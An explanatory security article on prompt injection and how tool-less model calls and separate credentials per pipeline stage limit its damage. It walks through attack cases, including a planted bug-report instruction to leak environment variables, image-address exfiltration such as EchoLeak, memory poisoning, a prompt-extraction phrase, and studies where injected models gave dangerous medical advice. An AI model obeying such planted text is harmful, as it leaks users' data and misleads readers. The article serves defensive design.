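# Limiting the damage of prompt injection with tool-less models and separate credentials for each pipeline stage

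## Why limit a model's powers instead of relying on it to resist injection?

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Programs built on language models read emails, web pages, documents and bug reports written by strangers, any of which can contain such text. Developers can try to make the model ignore hostile instructions through training, filters or carefully worded prompts. Or they can assume that some hostile instructions will get through, and design the software so that a hijacked model has little power to do harm.

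According to a short history by AI Engineer, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022, and in 2023 Greshake and collaborators demonstrated attacks through material that an application had retrieved. In these attacks, called indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text where the model will read it and never talks to the model. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the program. Jailbreaking is a separate problem, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by asking how to make a weapon. An injection typically harms someone other than the attacker, namely the person the program runs for.

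### How text turns into action

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the document to work on all go into the same sequence. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens". Chat systems put markers between these parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but the weighting is a learned tendency that no other software enforces.

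Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Nobody has found an equally dependable defence for language models, because a model has to interpret a document to summarise it.

Suppose an open-source project runs a program every night that collects new bug reports from its public tracker, uses a model to summarise them and posts the summaries on the project's page. Anyone with a free account can file a report. Somebody files one called "Crash on startup" and, in its last paragraph, tells "automated triage systems" to add the machine's environment variables to the summary as diagnostic information.

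The model only produces text, so it can't do this without the software around it. A developer writes tools, which are functions such as "read a file", "run a command" or "post a comment", and describes them to the model. When the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, usually a function name with its arguments, the software runs that function, appends the result to the token sequence and calls the model again. Developers call a system that works in this loop an agent. If the summariser has a command-line tool, the planted paragraph has to make the model output one well-formed request to list the environment variables and another to post the result.

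Those variables are worth stealing because programs often use them to store credentials, which are secrets, such as API keys or access tokens, that let their holder use a service or change something. The summariser needs one credential to call the model and another to post. Unless the posting token's creator restricted its permissions, it may also let its holder change the project's code or publish a release. The whole program executes on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine, and by default everything running there can read the same variables.

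A developer can instead split the program into stages that run as separate jobs, each with its own inputs and credentials. Each stage passes only a defined output to the next. The summariser splits naturally into a model stage, which calls the model on strangers' text, and a publishing stage, which posts the result with ordinary code.

### Three older ideas

In the agent version of the summariser, the software holds the posting token and uses it at the model's request, so the model never needs to see it. Norm Hardy described this arrangement in 1988 as the confused deputy. His example was a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write in a system directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user with no right to touch the billing file named it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system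 had checked that the compiler could write there, but nothing had checked on whose behalf it was writing. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise warns that an agent's valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions anybody authorised.

Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler a capability, a single object combining a file's name with permission to write to it, so that the compiler would use only authority the user already had. This is harder with a language model, because the model processes the developer's words and a stranger's in the same computation, and the resulting request carries no reliable label of whose words caused it. Hardy's case shows that the harm comes from the authority a program holds, even when the program isn't malicious, but the practical remedy for models is blunter than his because it removes that authority altogether.

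Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. For the summariser, this means a token that can post a comment but can't publish a release. The principle alone doesn't require two stages, though. A summariser written as one program needs both the model key and the posting token, so it can follow the principle and still put both within reach of the same injection.

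Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described privilege separation in 2003, in their work on OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines. An OpenSSH server needs full administrative rights to start a session as any user, and it also has to parse data from strangers who have not logged in yet. They split the server into two processes. An unprivileged process handles the network data, and a small privileged one, the monitor, checks and answers a short list of requests. An attacker who finds a bug in the exposed process gets only that process's rights and whatever the monitor's permitted requests allow. The same principle, separating the code that handles strangers' data from the code that holds the power, applies to a pipeline, where the model stage corresponds to the exposed process and the publishing stage to the monitor. The analogy is imperfect because programmers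 can patch a parsing bug once they find it, whereas a model's susceptibility to instructions in its input is hard to separate from the ability that makes it useful.

### Harm needs three things at once

A prompt injection can do damage only if hostile text reaches the model, the model has access to something valuable, and the model can act on it or send it out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack. Two well-known versions of this argument differ in ways that affect the summariser.

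| | Willison's lethal trifecta (June 2025) | Meta's Agents Rule of Two (October 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile text | "Exposure to untrusted content" | A: "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Something valuable | "Access to your private data" | B: "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| A way out | "The ability to externally communicate" in a way that could serve to steal the data | C: "An agent can change state or communicate externally" |

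Willison warns users to avoid combining all three parts of the trifecta, because a system that does so lets an attacker steal private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this a design limit. Until research makes it possible to reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent "must satisfy no more than two" of A, B and C within a session. If a task needs all three without a fresh context window, the agent should not run autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

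The larger difference is in what counts as harm. Willison (2025) says in *Prompt injection* that his trifecta covers only data theft, and he welcomed "changing state" in Meta's version because it adds deletions, purchases and other damage that involves no leak. Suppose the summariser's runner held no private data, only the right to post under the project's name. The trifecta would then be incomplete, but under the Rule of Two the program would arguably still have all three properties, because the project's page is a sensitive system if users trust what appears there.

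That reading depends on how broadly B is defined. Meta's original diagram labelled every overlap of two properties "safe". Willison objected that an agent with only A and C, which can read hostile text and change things, can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to places that don't matter, such as a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on the developer's judgment of which systems are sensitive. A developer who leaves out a system that matters can follow the rule and still be exposed to a damaging attack.

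Meta's example is an email assistant, and its three fixes also apply to the summariser. The summariser could read reports only from trusted maintainers, which removes A but also defeats most of the program's purpose. It could run somewhere with nothing of value, which removes B. Or a person could approve each summary before it goes out, which restricts C. A fourth option is to separate the stages, so that the model stage keeps A and a stage that runs no model gets the power to post. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The rule also doesn't cover milder results of injection, such as false statements in the output, which are a real concern for a summariser.

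### How well do models resist?

Limiting a model's powers would be unnecessary if models could reliably ignore planted instructions. In October 2025, the evidence that added defences could make them do so looked very poor. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with methods adapted to each. Most of these defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, meaning that almost no attempts achieved the attacker's goal. The adapted attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

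The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or generic search methods with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence by repeatedly generating candidate texts, scoring them against the defended system, and generating variations of the best ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks for agents, two defences that reword the prompt let through as little as 1% of the benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against three of the four detectors that screen text for injections, and 71% succeeded against the fourth.

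The successful injections help explain why filters do badly. One told a calendar assistant that company policy required logging every rescheduled meeting by deleting a "temporary tracking file". Out of context, this reads like an ordinary office instruction, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many real ones. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario tested, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected subset.

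The study tested whether the defences could be broken and gave the attacker plenty of computing power, so its percentages don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The models and add-on defences it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since made some models much harder to inject. That progress is the best argument against designing everything on the assumption that a model's resistance will fail.

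The numbers in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, are impressive. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions because they worked across many models, in 37 scenarios. An attacker with one attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases, with ten attempts in 0.7% and with fifteen in 1.0%. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, stood at 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. In a separate browser test with Anthropic's full set of safeguards switched on, no attack succeeded in any of 110 scenarios. (Anthropic released the successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) records.)

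Gray Swan also built a stronger, automated attacker for coding tasks. It was optimised on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that 56.87% of the attacker's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded and that it broke 38 of the 40 scenarios. With extra probes that inspect incoming text for injections, the share of successful attempts fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios.

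However, every successful injection without probes was against an older model. Anthropic's service uses a classifier to reroute requests that look like dangerous security work to Claude Opus 4.8, and about 64% of the requests in this test were rerouted. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests, and no injection succeeded. This is good evidence that the newer model resists injection, but the rerouting may have kept the hardest attacks from reaching it. Even if the 2,826 requests were a fair and independent sample, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in a thousand.

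The rerouting is itself a problem for whoever runs the summariser, because they chose a model with a published resistance rate and a different model may answer. Resistance also doesn't rise steadily with each release or with model size. Without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Anthropic's larger Opus 5 and 19.47% against its smaller Sonnet 5. Simula's outside review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes Mythos 5 and its safeguards, released before the 5.1 models, as less effective at blocking injections, and notes comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

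Anthropic calls the stronger attacker's threat model highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and repeated attempts raise the chance that somebody notices. This is a fair point about a company's private email assistant, but a weaker one about an open-source project that publishes its automation, including the prompt. An attacker can copy the summariser, pay for access to the same model, test a few thousand bug reports in private and file only the one that works.

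### What a small failure rate is worth to an attacker

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

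The first row is the filter that catches "95% of attacks", a figure that Willison says vendors like to quote and that he considers a failing grade in web security. The third row is roughly Fable 5.1 against Gray Swan's fixed attacks. The third row is a large improvement over the first because the attacker needs fifty times as many attempts, but that may not be much when an attempt consists of filing a bug report.

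Treating attempts as independent is a simplification that probably overstates the risk to any one target. Against Opus 5 with probes, the weaker version of Gray Swan's attacker succeeded in 0.39% of attempts. If that rate had held evenly across the 40 scenarios, 200 attempts at each should have broken about 22 of them, but the attacker broke 11. Successes cluster, so some targets are easier to break and others may withstand attacks for a very long time. An attacker who can choose among targets will look for the easier ones.

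Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which exposes every agent that summarises it to the attack. If somebody files the same report with 5,000 projects and the average success rate is 0.1%, the expected number of successes is five, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If each report costs one cent to produce and file, each success costs about ten dollars, which is much less than the value of a token that can publish a release of popular software.

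The expected loss is roughly *n* × *p* × *d*, where *d* is the damage that one successful injection does. Better models lower *p*, and limiting the model's powers lowers *d*. Because the factors multiply, lowering either one reduces the loss, so a developer who separates the stages should still prefer a model that is hard to inject. But *p* is hard to know, because it depends on attacks that nobody has written yet and on which model the provider uses that day. A large part of *d* is easier to know, because a developer can read in the configuration which tools and credentials each job has. If the model stage has no posting token, an injection cannot use that token from there, however many times an attacker tries.

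This holds only as long as the separation is real. In the 2026 attack on the coding assistant Cline, a shared cache connected two workflows that looked separate. Some tasks also need a system that both reads strangers' text and takes actions. Willison's Dual LLM pattern is meant for these tasks and uses a separate model for each job. The summariser is an easier case because its model only has to produce text.

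### The principle

Designers should assume that whoever writes the text a model reads can control what the model writes. That model should therefore have no tools, and no stage should have both access to the model and permission to publish.

The principle combines two measures. A tool-less transformation is a model call that takes text and returns text, with no way for the model to request any other operation. Per-stage credential isolation gives each stage only the credentials it needs and keeps model access and publishing rights apart. Neither is enough alone. If a tool-less summariser runs in the same process as the posting token, a single bug in the output handling could expose the token. If a summariser has isolated credentials but also a command-line tool, it can't post anything from its model stage, but instructions in a stranger's bug report can still cause it to run commands on that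 runner and search for the model key.

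## What can an injected model still do if it has no tools?

In a tool-less transformation, ordinary code written in advance fills a fixed template with text, sends it to the model in one request that offers no tools, and stores the reply as a string. The program doesn't search the reply for commands, and nothing in the reply can cause another call to the model. For the bug-report summariser, the template holds the developer's instructions and the night's reports, and the string is the summary.

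A model can use tools only through the code around it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the example of a request written as "action:search_email" followed by the search terms. If no code scans the output for such requests, this line is just text in a summary, and no search runs however often an attacker gets the model to write it.

### Why a persuasive injection gains nothing

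*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) argues that once a model has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible" for that input to trigger any consequential action. A tool-less transformation meets this requirement within its own stage because that stage has no code for carrying out an action. Even a well-crafted injection can't change which operations the stage can perform.

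A summariser could instead have a command-line tool and a prompt telling the model never to use it on text from bug reports. If the model calls the tool anyway, the software still runs the command. Microsoft (2025) calls this kind of defence probabilistic, because it lowers the chance that an attack succeeds without ruling it out. A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, however unpredictable the model is. Software that blocks every command-line request would also be a deterministic defence, even if the model kept other tools, because code enforces the block.

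The guarantee covers only what the model stage does. The string still goes somewhere, and the attacker may have written it.

### What the attacker still controls

Suppose that an injection succeeds completely and the attacker decides what the summariser's model writes.

An attacker can still make the model's summary false or incomplete. Suppose the model summarizes bug reports for a project's maintainers, and one report describes a serious hole in the login code. An attacker who wants to exploit the hole can file a second report telling the model to leave out anything about logins. The maintainers then read a summary that doesn't mention the hole, which is harder to notice than a false statement would be.

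This attack needs both reports in the same prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same weakness in a program that summarises product reviews, which they call "not even an agent" because it uses no tools. A planted review can promote one product and discredit its rivals. They propose processing each review in a separate model call, limiting the output to fixed categories such as "good price", and having the program combine the results. A planted review can then distort only its own result, which its author could also do by writing a glowing review. The bug-report summariser could also process each report separately, but the model could then no longer detect that two reports describe the same bug.

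The attacker can also produce a wrong verdict. Suppose the summariser labels each report "urgent", "normal" or "duplicate", and code rejects any other label. The attacker can still choose among those three, and so can get a dangerous bug labelled "duplicate". A verdict can change even when the text around it looks right. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) tested hidden instructions in papers that models were reviewing. For most of the models, the instructions clearly shifted the ratings but had little effect on the summaries in the same reviews. An editor who checked only the summary against the paper would probably have trusted the rating too.

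An injected model can disclose anything confidential in its prompt. If the developer adds the maintainers' private notes to the template to help the model rank the bugs, an attacker can plant a paragraph with instructions to include those notes in the summary. If the model complies, the publishing stage will post them on a public page.

An injection can also waste computation, for example by asking for an endless summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list resource exhaustion among attackers' possible aims. If each report gets one call and output length is capped, the developer can calculate the worst case in advance. At $10 per million output tokens and a cap of 2,000 tokens, the output of each call costs at most two cents, so 500 reports a night cost at most $10. An agent has no such limit unless the developer adds one, because each tool result can lead to another call. Someone could still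 flood the system with 50,000 reports, but that doesn't require an injection.

Finally, the attacker can try to mislead whoever reads the summary. The summary might tell users to fix a crash by running a command the attacker chose, or give a false address for the project's security team. People who would be wary of such advice in a stranger's bug report may follow it when it appears under the project's name.

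### Harm through the reader alone

Scammers have already defrauded people by getting fake customer service numbers into answers from Google's and OpenAI's systems, according to OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025). In one case, reported by Android Authority, the business owner Alex Rivlin tried to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise by calling a number from an AI Overview, the summary that Google shows with its search results. Rivlin gave credit card details to the person who answered, and unauthorised purchases followed. Notebookcheck adds that the card company blocked the charges and Rivlin lost nothing.

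The problem persisted in March 2026, when Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* described it again. Scammers probably publish the numbers on obscure websites next to the names of real companies. This planted content needn't include any instructions to the model, so these cases may not be prompt injection in the strict sense. But they show that incorrect text alone can cause harm if a reader acts on it.

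Experiments with real injections have so far relied on simulated readers. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who controls only the text about its own product. The seller knows nothing about the customer, so the planted text gives the assistant general instructions to keep the product in focus, connect it to what the customer needs, and offer help with the next step. A GPT-5 assistant with access to the customer's preferences then makes a recommendation, and another model, playing the customer, accepts or declines it.

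The planted text raised acceptance of the seller's product in all 18 combinations of assistant environment and simulated customer, even though the assistant got no new permissions and the product facts stayed the same. Each condition had 144 cases with three products to choose from. Acceptance rose by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. In a third of the cases, the product was worse than its rivals in quality and cost, although it always met the customer's basic requirements. Accurately connecting the product to the customer's own needs mattered more than adding detail to the proposal, which suggests the assistant's knowledge of the customer made the manipulation more effective.

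*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun et al., 2025) reports on simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with an injection, compared with 4 of 108 without one. Some injections included invented clinical studies. In an October 2025 follow-up, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five injection attempts on each model, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

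Those samples are small, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Lee and colleagues also added the injection to the patient's own message, as malicious code in a browser could. This is probably an easier way to inject a model than through a document it has to summarise. But the experiment still shows how harmful a model's output can be even when it is only advice.

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports a randomised experiment on how real people respond to AI summaries. The 2,004 participants viewed mock search pages on publicly debated issues, and those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position in their attitudes, intended behaviour and the policies they supported. The experiment involved no injection, but together with Wang and colleagues' measurements of how planted text affects recommendations, it makes it likely that an injected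 summary would influence real readers. Neither study measured how large that influence would be.

In its 2025 account, Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend, and says the influence is often harmless. That standard is reasonable for a rude joke in a bug summary but less so for the false phone number, because a company could call the number a quality problem while the person who rang it loses money.

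### Why secrets must stay out of the prompt

All these harms arise because the attacker can control the model's output. Let *c* stand for everything in the prompt except the attacker's text. The attacker may not know *c* but can write instructions about it, such as "repeat everything above this line". In the worst case, the output is *f*(*c*), where the attacker chooses *f* from the functions the model can compute. The model stage only passes this string on. Apart from the computation it uses, the attack can do harm only through what downstream readers and programs do with the string.

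If the model's input *c* contains nothing confidential, the attacker could have written the output *f*(*c*) without the model's help. The injection then gives the attacker only an audience and its trust in the summariser. A maintainer can estimate the damage by imagining that the project let strangers write the nightly summary. That would be a nuisance if a few developers read the summary as plain text with a note about where it came from, but a disaster if a script ran commands it found there.

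If *c* contains secrets, the string can carry information that the attacker couldn't have supplied, and any way for the attacker to see the output can leak it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a model without tools "still has access to any sensitive data it might have been given". Telling the model to keep the data confidential is another probabilistic defence. A filter that searches the output for the secret will miss it if the injection asks for an encoded version, and an attacker can have the model encode data in invisible characters.

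The dependable way to stop an injected model from leaking a secret is to keep the secret out of its prompt. The key for calling the model never has to be there, because the program can send it in a part of the request that doesn't become tokens. Unpublished security reports can go through a separate run whose output only the security team sees. Different users' data should also be kept in separate calls. If one call summarises messages for several customers, one of them can write a message that makes the model reveal what the others wrote. Developers should also write their own instructions assuming that strangers will eventually read them.

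### Links and images as a way out

Even if the summary is kept private, displaying it may send part of it to the attacker. An attacker can inject an instruction to include an image hosted on their server and to add the confidential data to the image's address. When a browser displays the summary, it requests the image from that address, and the attacker's server can record the whole address, including the data, without anybody clicking on anything. An ordinary link sends the data in the same way once somebody clicks on it.

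Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* says that its author reported the image leak to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023, and that Microsoft restricted image loading in Bing Chat that May.

Messaging apps can leak data through a link that nobody clicks. Slack and Telegram fetch the page behind a link to show a preview, and that request sends the full address, including any data an injected model put in it (PromptArmor, *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*). PromptArmor found that the agent program OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram, and that turning off previews stopped the leak. Willison (2024) notes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a program posting to Slack can disable previews for its message. If the summariser posts to a Slack channel, the publishing stage should use this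 setting, because its message could otherwise trigger a request to the attacker's server even though that stage runs no model.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known case. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security reported in January 2025 that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, the software retrieved that email along with internal documents and put them into the same prompt. The model's answer then included an image address containing confidential data, and the software displaying the answer sent out that data when it requested the image.

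Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send an email on its own. Microsoft had also added a classifier to detect injections, a filter to remove external links, and a list of sites the display could load images from. The attack got past all three. It got past the list because an approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers didn't need to do anything. The last step of the leak needed only the model's text and a display that loaded images, although Copilot isn't strictly a tool-less transformation, because the software around it searches for documents. The leak also required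 an attacker's email and confidential files to be in the same prompt, which is the risk described in the argument about *c*.

Other products have since had similar flaws. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how GitHub Copilot Chat could leak private source code, again through the company's own infrastructure. GitHub responded by disabling images in the chat completely. In July 2025 Microsoft wrote that it had deterministically blocked the image route and certain untrusted links. Less than a year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) disclosed another chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could expose emails and files after a single click. The Next Web reports that the click was on a genuine Microsoft address and that Microsoft rated the problem critical. Code can block a known route with complete reliability and still leave others open, so disabling images completely, as GitHub did,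 looks like the better approach for a program that doesn't need them.

Assistants that browse the web can't avoid links so easily. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites isn't enough because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI instead lets its agents automatically fetch only addresses that an independent crawler has already found on the public web. An address newly assembled from a user's private data is unlikely to be among them. If the crawler hasn't found an address, the system prompts the agent to try a different site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI says this protects against quiet leaks through the address but doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

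### Willison's rules from 2023

Willison already covered most of this in his 2023 post, which gives a short set of rules for any model exposed to untrusted content. The first rule is that the model must not be able to take further actions that could be abused. A model that only transforms its input meets this rule because it has no tools.

The remaining rules apply if the untrusted content might mix with private data that someone could want to steal. The system may call only APIs (interfaces to other software) trusted not to leak data, and the model must not generate outbound links or images. Elsewhere in the post, Willison allows links to addresses on an approved list.

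A summariser that handles only public reports doesn't need the second group of rules to prevent data theft, though removing links is still sensible because an injected link can take readers to a fraudulent page. A summariser that also handles private reports needs the whole group, and code has to enforce it by stripping links and images from the string before anybody sees it. The developer also has to check how the summary is displayed, since many programs turn plain web addresses into links.

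Willison calls the rules "extremely limiting" for a personal assistant, which is supposed to act on private data, but they restrict the summariser very little. The rules still leave one way to steal data without a link or an image. An injected summary can show the reader a block of encoded text and promise something amusing if they paste it into a certain website. Willison generally distrusts using AI to detect injections, but he suggests that a second model could warn users about such requests, because a false alarm does little harm when it only produces a warning. The rules also don't prevent false summaries or wrong verdicts, since those require neither private data nor a way to send it out.

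### Tools that return unnoticed

A developer can believe that a model has no tools and be wrong, because several common features restore them.

Some providers offer web search, page fetching or code execution that runs on their own servers. The developer's program still sends one request and receives one string, so the call looks like a tool-less transformation. But during that request the model may fetch several pages, and each address can carry data from the prompt. Claude's page-fetching tool was designed to prevent such leaks, but Ayush Paul found a hole in the design, according to a 2026 entry in Willison's collection of posts on data theft through injection. A developer therefore has to check which features the request enables and which ones the provider turns on by default.

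Memory is another such feature. Many assistants save facts from one conversation and use them in later ones, so text the model reads today can affect what it writes next month. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to exploit this. The companies had mostly hidden them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft didn't measure how many attempts worked, and its examples of serious harm, such as a firm losing its reserves on a bad investment, are hypothetical.

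A developer might give the summariser a memory without calling it one, for example by adding yesterday's summary to today's prompt so that the model can skip bugs it has already covered. An injection on Monday can then place instructions in Monday's summary, and the model will read them on Tuesday even if a maintainer has deleted the original report. If the program instead keeps a list of processed report numbers and filters out those reports itself, no model output has to return to the prompt.

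The least obvious case is a general agent program used as if it were a plain model call. Command-line coding agents are convenient to call from a script, and a developer may disable the tools that write files or run commands but overlook the risk of leaving the file-reading tool enabled. That tool can expose credentials held on the runner, as a flaw in the file-reading tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has shown. An injection can use a file-reading tool to bring any file the program can open into the prompt, including a process's environment variables, which Linux makes available as a file. The model can then disclose anything the runner lets the program read, however carefully the developer wrote the template.

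## How are credentials divided between the stages of a pipeline?

The damage a forgotten file-reading tool can do depends on which credentials the developer left on the same runner. OpenAI's *Review code changes for security* includes a complete example of how to divide them. The example runs on GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub, and reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. A GitHub Actions workflow consists of jobs, each with its own access token from GitHub, and the workflow file can list what each token may do.

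### OpenAI's two-job workflow

When somebody opens or updates a pull request, a review job downloads the code and runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a prompt to look for security problems. This job has the OpenAI key and a GitHub token that can only read the repository. Codex works in a read-only sandbox, which keeps the commands it runs from changing files or using the network. GitHub passes Codex's final message to a posting job, where a short script publishes it as a comment. The posting job has a token that can write to pull requests and issues, but it runs no model and never receives the OpenAI key.

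| Stage | Credentials | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review job | OpenAI key; GitHub token that can read the code | The pull request and the code around it | One message |
| Posting job | GitHub token that can write to issues and pull requests | The message; the pull request's number, supplied by GitHub | One comment |

An attacker who hijacks Codex through text in the pull request controls the words of one comment. The script takes the pull request's number from GitHub's record of the event, so the attacker can't choose where the comment appears. But a comment that reports no problems may still persuade a maintainer to accept a change with a security hole. It can also contain anything Codex could read. In a private repository this matters less than it sounds, since the people who can see the comment can usually see the code too.

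If the attacker also escapes the sandbox and takes over the review job's machine, they can copy private code out and try to extract the OpenAI key. They can run up charges on a stolen key until somebody revokes it. They still can't post anything except through the message.

An attacker who controlled the posting job could create, edit and close issues and pull requests throughout the repository while the job ran, but couldn't change the code or call the model. This is far more access than posting one comment requires, but GitHub has no permission for commenting alone. To take control of the job, the attacker would need a flaw in the posting script or its dependencies.

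The workflow follows only half of the principle, since it separates credentials but gives Codex tools for reading files and running commands. The example accepts very little text from strangers. It skips pull requests from forks, which are the copies of a repository where outsiders normally prepare changes. According to OpenAI's *Security* guide, the Codex action (a packaged step that workflows can reuse) runs by default only for people who can already write to the repository. Hostile text can still arrive in code that a trusted colleague copied from elsewhere. A project that opens the workflow to everyone will rely on the separation of credentials much more than the published example does.

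### The same two jobs with the permission in the wrong place

OpenAI's general example for the Codex action also has a model job and a posting job, but for a while it gave the write permission to the wrong one. In the version of OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* that was online in March and May 2026, the model job's token could write to pull requests, and Codex could change files on the runner. The posting job listed no permissions, so it received the repository's default permissions. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from the security nonprofit OWASP recommends a read-only default, which would have prevented the job from posting. A permissive default would have let it change the project's code.

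The misplaced permission was probably hard to exploit. GitHub's standard download step saves the job's token in a configuration file next to the code unless the workflow disables this, and the May version didn't disable it. An injected Codex could therefore have read the token, but the sandbox blocked network access by default, so Codex couldn't have used it directly. Codex could have hidden the token in its final message, but GitHub cancels a job's token when the job ends, and the posting job starts only after that. A developer who loosened the sandbox would have lost most of this protection.

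The example in OpenAI's *Codex Manual* is now correct. By early June 2026, it showed a model job that could only read the repository and didn't save its token, and a posting job with the write permissions. The action's README had already divided the permissions this way in October 2025, and still did in September 2026. So for some months, two official pages about the same tool differed on which job should be able to write. Developers who copied the manual's example in the spring should check the permission lines, because a workflow can have two jobs without properly separating their permissions.

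Other OpenAI examples used only one job. In May 2026, the job in *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* had the OpenAI key, a GitHub token and permission to write to pull requests. The job in *Use Codex CLI to automatically fix CI failures* (2025) had the OpenAI key and permission to change the repository, and it also ran the project's own code. (CI, or continuous integration, means automatically building and testing each change.) OpenAI has since archived the CI recipe with a warning: "Do not copy that credential and permission layout."

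OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes the replacement, in which Codex writes a fix in a job that can only read the repository, and the job saves the changes as a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove. A second job, which has write access but no OpenAI key, applies the patch to a new branch and opens a pull request. An attacker who controls the patch can get a change proposed under the project's name, but somebody still has to merge it. GitHub also stops most events caused by a job's token from starting new workflows, so opening this pull request doesn't automatically run the patched code in the project's other workflows.

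### A four-stage version

The bug-report summariser can use the same division with two more stages. A fetching stage collects the reports, and a checking stage examines the summary before it goes out. GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents, divides its work similarly.

| Stage | Credentials | Input | Output | What an attacker gains by controlling it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
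| Fetch | Token that can read the tracker | New bug reports | File of report numbers and texts | Choice of what the model reads; any private reports the token can reach |
| Transform | Model key | That file and a fixed template | Summary, as a string | Choice of the summary; use of the model key |
| Check | None | The string and the report numbers | The same string, or a refusal | Approval for any string |
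| Publish | Token that can post to the project's page | The approved string | One post | The right to post anything there |

If the tracker is public, the fetching stage may not need a credential, and separating it from the model stage has little benefit. Separation is much more useful when the tracker also holds unpublished security reports, because the token that can read them stays on a machine where no model runs, and the fetching code controls which reports the model sees.

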